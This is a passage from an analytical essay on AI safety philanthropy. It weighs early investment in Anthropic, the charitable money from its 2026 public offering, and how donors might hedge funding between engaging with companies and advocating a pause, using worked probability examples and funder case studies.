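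When a critic asked whether the safety work his money supported had made up for the extra competition, Tallinn accepted that this was an open question. He said that the broader question of whether an action does more good than harm also comes up repeatedly in debates over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants.

### Approval, criticism and like-minded investors

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, also declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and views on safety, and to stay out of activities he thought would make human extinction more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

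Tallinn agrees that investing signals approval and that this is a real drawback. It made him hesitate at the time, and he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and had first persuaded him that AI was dangerous. But it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

Another critic argued that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticise it later. The critic suggested that investors publish their specific concerns before they put money in, so that engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for and outsiders could hold the executives to account. Tallinn replied that he almost never worries that a start-up outside AI will do more harm than good. This doesn't address the suggestion, which was for investors who do have such worries. His interview with Semafor shows that a shareholder can criticise Anthropic in public,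 though this may be harder for people who depend on the company for their salary or most of their savings.

Tallinn himself raised a further objection, which he called fair, based on functional decision theory. Under this theory, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Suppose ten investors each offer a tenth of a funding round, and the company could replace any three of them but no more. Each investor can truthfully say that the round would go ahead without them. But if all ten act on this reasoning, they fund a company that could not have raised the money if they had all refused. The theory therefore implies that each investor should judge the policy of investing rather than their own investment alone.

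Dai rejected this use of the theory, even though it supported his decision, because he considers the research too unsettled to apply to real choices. He also suspects that people differ so much in their ethics, risk tolerance and views on AI that one person's decision is tied to hardly anyone else's. Tallinn thinks he and Dai could plausibly count as reasoning alike, and notes that his policy has in practice matched those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

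The objection doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory, because a few investors who know each other could agree not to invest. But this would stop a company only if nobody outside the group could take their place. Venture capitalists who don't worry about AI would not have joined such an agreement, so the objection still depends on how replaceable the worried investors were.

### The money from Anthropic's public offering

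Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the largest public offering in history. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

The offering could release a great deal of money for charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion at a share price of about $95, covering a charitable fund that Anthropic owns, the shares employees have pledged, and the company's matching gifts. At the record price of 3 December, the same shares would be worth about $200 billion. The estimate leaves out the seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's prospectus describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable, and most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring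 2027.

Much of this money will go to other causes. The first gifts from a $50 million commitment to San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits funded services such as a food bank and a winter shelter. But AI safety is a small field. One rough estimate puts donations to its nonprofits at $1.6 billion in 2026, so even 1% of the $156 billion would roughly equal a year's giving.

For the remaining donors, this weakens the case for mission hedging. If AI advances quickly and Anthropic prospers, many other people who care about AI safety will be rich too, and each further dollar may achieve less. In the example above, AI shares beat the broad fund only if a dollar does more good in the fast world than in the slow one. If other donors' gifts reduced the good done by each million dollars in the fast world from 3 units to 0.8, the AI shares would average 100 units and the broad fund 108. Donors who already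 hold Anthropic shares therefore have reason to sell some when they can and buy something that would pay off if Anthropic failed.

### How the source of the money tilts the hedge

Many people in AI safety worry that these new donors will favour company engagement over pause advocacy. People who chose to work for Anthropic or invest in it are more likely than most people to believe that a careful company can build advanced AI safely. They would also lose money if governments stopped Anthropic from training better models. After giving away 80% of their shares, the founders would still hold about $28 billion at the offering price, and they would lose $14 billion of that if a pause halved the share price.

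Donors who planned to keep nothing might still be reluctant, because the same fall would take $56 billion from what the founders have pledged to charity. This matters less for a donor who gives only to AI safety, since a successful pause would also reduce the need for the money, which is how a mission hedge should work. But a donor who wants to buy malaria nets would have less to spend on them, and a pause would do nothing to reduce malaria.

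The two best-known early investors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, only partly fit this pattern. Tallinn helped found the institute behind the pause letter. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz worries that AI, including Anthropic's, is advancing too quickly for society to control. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, its budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

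Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, so not all money from AI companies goes to technical research. But shareholders find it much easier to support safeguards that let companies keep building than to support a halt. Nobody can yet measure how much this biases funding, because most of the money has not been donated.

If the bias is real, the existing donors may be unable to correct it. Suppose they give $1 billion a year, with 69% going to engagement and 31% to pause advocacy, the best split in the earlier example with square-root returns and a 60% chance that insiders can steer the companies. If new donors add another $1 billion and give 95% of it to engagement, pause advocacy's share of the total drops to 18%. To bring it back to 31%, the existing donors would have to give pause advocacy 57% of their own money. If the new donors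 add $4 billion instead, split the same way, pause advocacy would get only 24% of the total even if the existing donors gave it everything.

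## Credibility, coherence and who should fund each side

A donor who wants to correct that imbalance will pay campaigners to attack companies that other grantees, perhaps the donor's own, rely on for access. Critics say such a donor loses credibility, a complaint that combines three different problems. The donor's beliefs may contradict each other, the beliefs may be consistent while the grants look contradictory, or people may blame the grantees for one another's actions because the same donor funds them all.

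### Contradictions, real and apparent

Contradictory beliefs lead to bad grants even if nobody outside notices. Suppose a foundation's engagement officer assumes an 80% chance that insiders can steer AI companies, while its pause officer assumes an 80% chance that they can't. If each project succeeds half the time when the assumption behind it is right, as in the two-project example, each officer reports a 40% chance of success. A third project with a 35% chance whether or not insiders can steer then looks like the worst of the three. But if the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that insiders can steer, the pause project has only a 20% chance. Replacing it with the third project would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 54.5%. The foundation can avoid this mistake by requiring both officers to use the same written set of probabilities.

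Clear public examples are hard to find, because foundations rarely publish the probabilities behind their grants. The nearest is one reader's accusation that Dustin Moskovitz changed his explanation for a funding decision. In 2024, Good Ventures, his and Cari Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz at first seemed to agree that reputation was a main reason, then objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. Limited time and reputation are compatible explanations, since a grant that attracts criticism takes up the time of whoever has to defend it. Moskovitz also said he generally believed the areas were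 valuable, which is consistent with leaving them to donors who have more time for them.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which advises Good Ventures and other donors on grants, has made grants that look contradictory. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes two papers from groups that Coefficient Giving had funded. One found that AI language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The papers examined somewhat different conditions, and a funder can want both studies without accepting both findings. Funding both is not a hedge, because the studies help settle the question and a hedge pays off while the question is still open.

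A public explanation can help in such cases, because outsiders don't know the funder's reasons. It helps less when people blame a donor and its grantees for each other's actions. Many people in San Francisco dislike Moskovitz and Tuna for their perceived support of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though Moskovitz says he did not even vote for him. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Good Ventures published a statement explaining this, but Moskovitz says it helped only a little.

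Criticism of one grantee can also hurt a funder's other grantees. Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Moskovitz worried that this research could make other safety work look foolish by suggesting that people in AI safety mainly fear a conscious machine turning on its makers. He thought another donor could fund it with less harm. A commenter replied that most of the recent bad press had been about areas that Good Ventures was continuing to fund.

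Political opponents can deliberately exploit the fact that groups share a donor. In his July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht argues that a close-knit cluster of AI safety funders is easy to raise money and run advertisements against. His main example is a Democratic primary in New York in which Public First, a network of political committees that supports AI safeguards, spent heavily for Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Leicht says Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start, so the race is better evidence that spending attracts opposition than that the opposition decided the result.

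### A hedge for the field without a hedge for each donor

If each donor funds only one side, opposing grantees don't share a donor, and the field can still be hedged. Suppose others have already funded two A projects in the two-project example, where A is 60% likely and one success is enough. The table shows how much the next grant adds to the chance of success.

| Already funded | Another A project adds | Another B project adds |
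|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two A projects | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Two A projects and one B project | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Two A projects and two B projects | 0.075 | 0.05 |

A small donor who can afford one project should fund B unless they are more than 80% confident in A. If others have already funded two engagement projects, a donor who is 75% sure that insiders can steer AI companies should therefore fund the pause campaign. The donor can consistently say that engagement is the better bet but that enough people have already made it. If every success counted equally, however, a third A project would add 0.30 and the donor should choose A.

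Donors who don't know each other's plans can overcorrect. Suppose two A projects are already funded, and four small donors each choose one more project at the same time. The best combination is one more A project and three B projects, which gives an 87.5% chance of at least one success. If all four notice the lack of B projects and choose B, the chance is 82.5%. If all four choose A because it is the more likely answer, the chance is only 59%. Overcorrecting is the much smaller mistake here, but the donors could avoid both by telling each other their plans.

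A small donor also needs to know how a larger one will respond. If a foundation had planned to fund the B project anyway, the small donor's gift only frees the foundation's money and in effect pays for whatever the foundation funds next.

For the same reason, people and organisations can specialise. A researcher who tests unreleased models for a company can't easily lead a protest outside its offices, and a campaigner who keeps telling legislators that a halt may be unnecessary won't persuade many of them to support one. Both do better work by choosing one approach and building the skills and contacts it requires. Leicht similarly argues that political groups have to commit to a strategy and can't cover the whole range themselves.

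Specialists are poorly placed to decide how much money each side should get, because they have usually chosen the approach they believe in and their jobs depend on it. If each donor also funds only the side they find more convincing, the split will depend on how much money each side's believers have. Somebody has to look at the total across donors, and donors have to be willing to fund the side they find less convincing when it is short of money.

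### When one donor dominates

A donor who supplies most of a field's money can decide the total alone, but the field then depends on that donor's health, patience and taste. A large foundation may provide nearly all of an area's funding while spending only 1% of its budget there. Moskovitz acknowledged in the discussion that having Good Ventures as the sole funder had made it harder to attract others and created further problems. He had hoped this was starting to change when the cryptocurrency company FTX became another large donor, but FTX collapsed. FTX's presence had not protected his reputation either, since outsiders treated him as another follower of its founder.

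Grantees may also start guessing what the main donor dislikes. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka argues that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund from about 2023. He says a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts describe the episode as one-sided, and Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost access to this funding. Moskovitz denies that reputation was the whole explanation, but he accepts from Habryka's account that his decisions discouraged people in ways he did not intend.

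A dominant donor can unbalance a hedge if its dislikes fall mostly on one side of a crux. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the AI governance programme, said in late 2024 that this should not put people off, because his team regularly recommended such work to other donors and a lack of good proposals held it back more than a lack of money. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do the work. Potential founders who assume that the main donor will say no may never write a proposal, so the donor's preferences may have contributed to the shortage.

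One commenter doubted that the field could have both a wide range of funders and a good reputation, because nobody can stop an independent donor from funding something that embarrasses everyone. For example, a donor who pays for disruptive protests can damage efforts to engage with companies, however careful other donors are.

### Ways to hold both sides

| Arrangement | What it does well | What it leaves unsolved |
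|---|---|---|
| One funder with a public explanation | One set of probabilities can guide the whole budget | Both sides still share a donor |
| Separate funds with different donors | Grantees on each side can truthfully say who does not pay them | Nobody controls the balance, and the donors may overcorrect |
| One donor with several independent evaluators | Minority views can win money | The donor's name is still on every grant |
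| Regranting, in which a donor gives money to someone else who chooses the final grants | People with local knowledge can act quickly | The public may still blame the original donor |

Moskovitz once proposed regranting to reduce the blame on him. His colleagues told him this was naive, because the public would hold him responsible even if others made the decisions, and he now agrees. Two separate funds have the same weakness if one person pays for both. Habryka thought any large new donor should set up a separate organisation, because Open Philanthropy's staff would still consider Moskovitz's reputation when advising another donor. Moskovitz thought more donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him.

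The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for Tallinn's giving, uses several evaluators, called recommenders. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how it combines their judgements. Each recommender specifies how much good another dollar would do for each applicant, given how much that applicant has already received. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their figures. The funder similarly specifies how much it values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the decisions among the recommenders. The 2024 round had a main track and two others, Freedom and Fairness, each with its own recommenders.

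The fund designed this process to favour grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everyone merely likes. In a simplified example, one recommender rates an engagement project at 10 and a pause project at 1, the other rates them at 2 and 8, and both rate a third project at 6.5. The third project has the highest average rating, at 6.5 against 6 for engagement and 4.5 for pause. But if each recommender directs half the money to their favourite, the engagement and pause projects get half each and the third gets nothing.

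Dividing the decisions therefore protects a minority view, but it can miss work that helps under either answer. In this example, the third project is the best choice if the two recommenders are equally likely to be right and returns are constant.

Relying on one person's enthusiasm also lets through more mistakes. If each of six recommenders has a 5% chance of wrongly loving a harmful proposal, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 26%. Discussion can catch such errors, though it may also make the recommenders think alike. The donor also keeps some influence. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) directed applicants to a statement of priorities by Jaan Tallinn, the largest funder in that round.

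### What Coefficient Giving funds

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has mostly avoided one-sided bets. Berger and Oehlsen divide its AI safety work into three parts: finding out what AI systems can do, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people and building organisations to respond to new risks. The first part includes testing whether systems can deceive the people training them or help someone make a biological weapon. Their essay's examples of valuable policy work include a California bill requiring safety practices from large developers, but no campaign to halt AI development.

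Muehlhauser said in 2024 that most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific measures, because the size and timing of the risks were uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether a policy goal would do good or harm, can greatly reduce the expected value of pursuing that goal. In 2020, for example, Muehlhauser did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research on which goals would help, along with research and advocacy for the goals it had come to support.

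This is a reasonable policy for a very large funder, whose mistakes would affect the whole field, but it is not neutral on every crux. Trained people and basic research are worth more if AI arrives late. If AI companies hire many of the people, the programme's value also depends on whether insiders can steer those companies. And if the largest funder keeps most of its money out of one-sided advocacy, other donors have to fund that advocacy. Muehlhauser says his team advises more than 20 other philanthropists, and that although they decline most of its recommendations, the recommended groups often get funding from one of them eventually. He also says that some organisations may prefer donors with no connection to AI companies. A group campaigning for an AI pause is an obvious example, since Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic.

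### Building a wider choice before the money arrives

Leicht thinks people who work at AI companies will soon have far more money to spend on politics than Washington's few AI safety groups can use well. He wants donors and foundations to prepare a "roster of uncorrelated bets", meaning groups whose successes and failures don't depend on the same political strategy.

Leicht believes the main groups have already committed to one strategy. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would turn the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law but override many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks these groups expect Congress to offer better terms later, and that they depend on a broad coalition, including labour unions and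 child safety groups, that would not accept the trade. He admits that he liked the draft but thinks it was unlikely to pass anyway. He worries that other politicians will now be afraid to propose a compromise.

Whether groups do better by refusing the trade now or making it depends on whether Congress will offer better terms later. But a single foundation that funded both kinds of group would waste money on the vote, as it would by funding campaigns for and against any bill. It could instead pay researchers to work out which trades would be acceptable, and leave the opposing campaigns to different donors. Leicht accepts that safety groups will sometimes fight each other, and thinks the competition would improve their proposals.

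In Leicht's account, the case for concentrating the money is that Democrats will drive technology regulation and can't win power without unions and child safety groups, so donors should join that coalition and fund it fully. He replies that money matters most in getting politicians to care about an issue. Once a group has an effective message and a few committed politicians, more money mostly goes into expensive elections where opponents can match it. One lost primary is weak evidence for this, but it is consistent with diminishing returns.

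Leicht says new groups need a record of work in Washington, senior staff whom politicians already trust, and time to test their messages, so they have to start before donors are ready. Future donors could announce now what they would support, so that founders know it will be funded. Established foundations could meanwhile pay for polling and help the first groups start. Donors would have to give up some control, because experienced political staff won't take instructions on tactics. Leicht doesn't say which groups should get the money, and he counts groups that call for a pause among the possibilities.

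### How large a hedge should be, and when to end it

A donor can decide how much to give each side by looking at what the whole field already spends. With square-root returns and a 60% chance that insiders can steer AI companies, the best share for pause advocacy was about 31% of the field's total. Suppose other donors spend $80 million on engagement and $10 million on pause advocacy. A donor with another $10 million should give it all to pause advocacy, which would still have only 20% of the total. A donor with $40 million should give $30 million to pause advocacy and $10 million to engagement, which brings the field to the best split. Either donor should give less to pause advocacy if its groups can't use that much money well, or if a sudden increase would seriously harm engagement.

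Assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, helps funders decide when to change the split. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify those that could fail within its lifetime. For each, they choose signposts, which are events that would show the assumption is failing or becoming more vulnerable. They also choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. A foundation that relies mainly on company engagement assumes that company leaders will act on warnings. Persuading a company to give outside testers a formal say over releases would be a shaping action, and funding a pause campaign would be a hedging action.

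The foundation has to choose its signposts in advance, because almost any event can later seem to support what people already believe. One signpost could be that a leading company delays a model, at real commercial cost, because its safety staff objected, and another could be that it releases a model despite their written objection. Suppose each event is twice as likely under the answer it supports, and repeated events are independent evidence. The table shows what the two funders in the two-project example should do if they start from a 60% chance that insiders can steer.

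| What happens | Chance that insiders can steer | Funder who pays for both projects | Small donor, after others have funded two engagement projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | One of each | Pause advocacy |
| One costly delay | 75% | Two engagement projects | Pause advocacy |
| Two costly delays | 86% | Two engagement projects | Engagement |
| One release despite objections | 43% | One of each | Pause advocacy |
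| Two releases despite objections | 27% | Two pause projects | Pause advocacy |

The two funders agree about the evidence but should move their money at different times. The calculation depends on a guess that each event is twice as likely under one answer as under the other. A company might delay a model because it fears a lawsuit, which would be weak evidence of whether its leaders listen to staff. The foundation should therefore write down what would count as a delay for safety reasons, and ask someone who doesn't manage either set of grants to judge whether one has happened.

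The foundation also needs a date for review, because no election or announcement will settle whether insiders can steer AI companies. An annual review is frequent enough to catch a change without grantees losing their money after one bad month. The foundation should also check whether both sides are failing for the same reason. If companies ignore their safety staff and governments can't enforce a halt, moving money from one side to the other won't help, and the foundation should look for work that depends on neither.

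A funder's rule for moving money should cover how it leaves an area. A commenter on Good Ventures' withdrawal compared it to a mass layoff, for which US employers have to give more notice. When a major donor leaves, many groups that its grants helped make dependent look for new money at once. A funder could promise from the start to give any grantee it drops a final year of support, and could keep a small grant going where a closed organisation would be hard to rebuild. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and considered a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, but any group that had already closed for lack of money could no longer apply.
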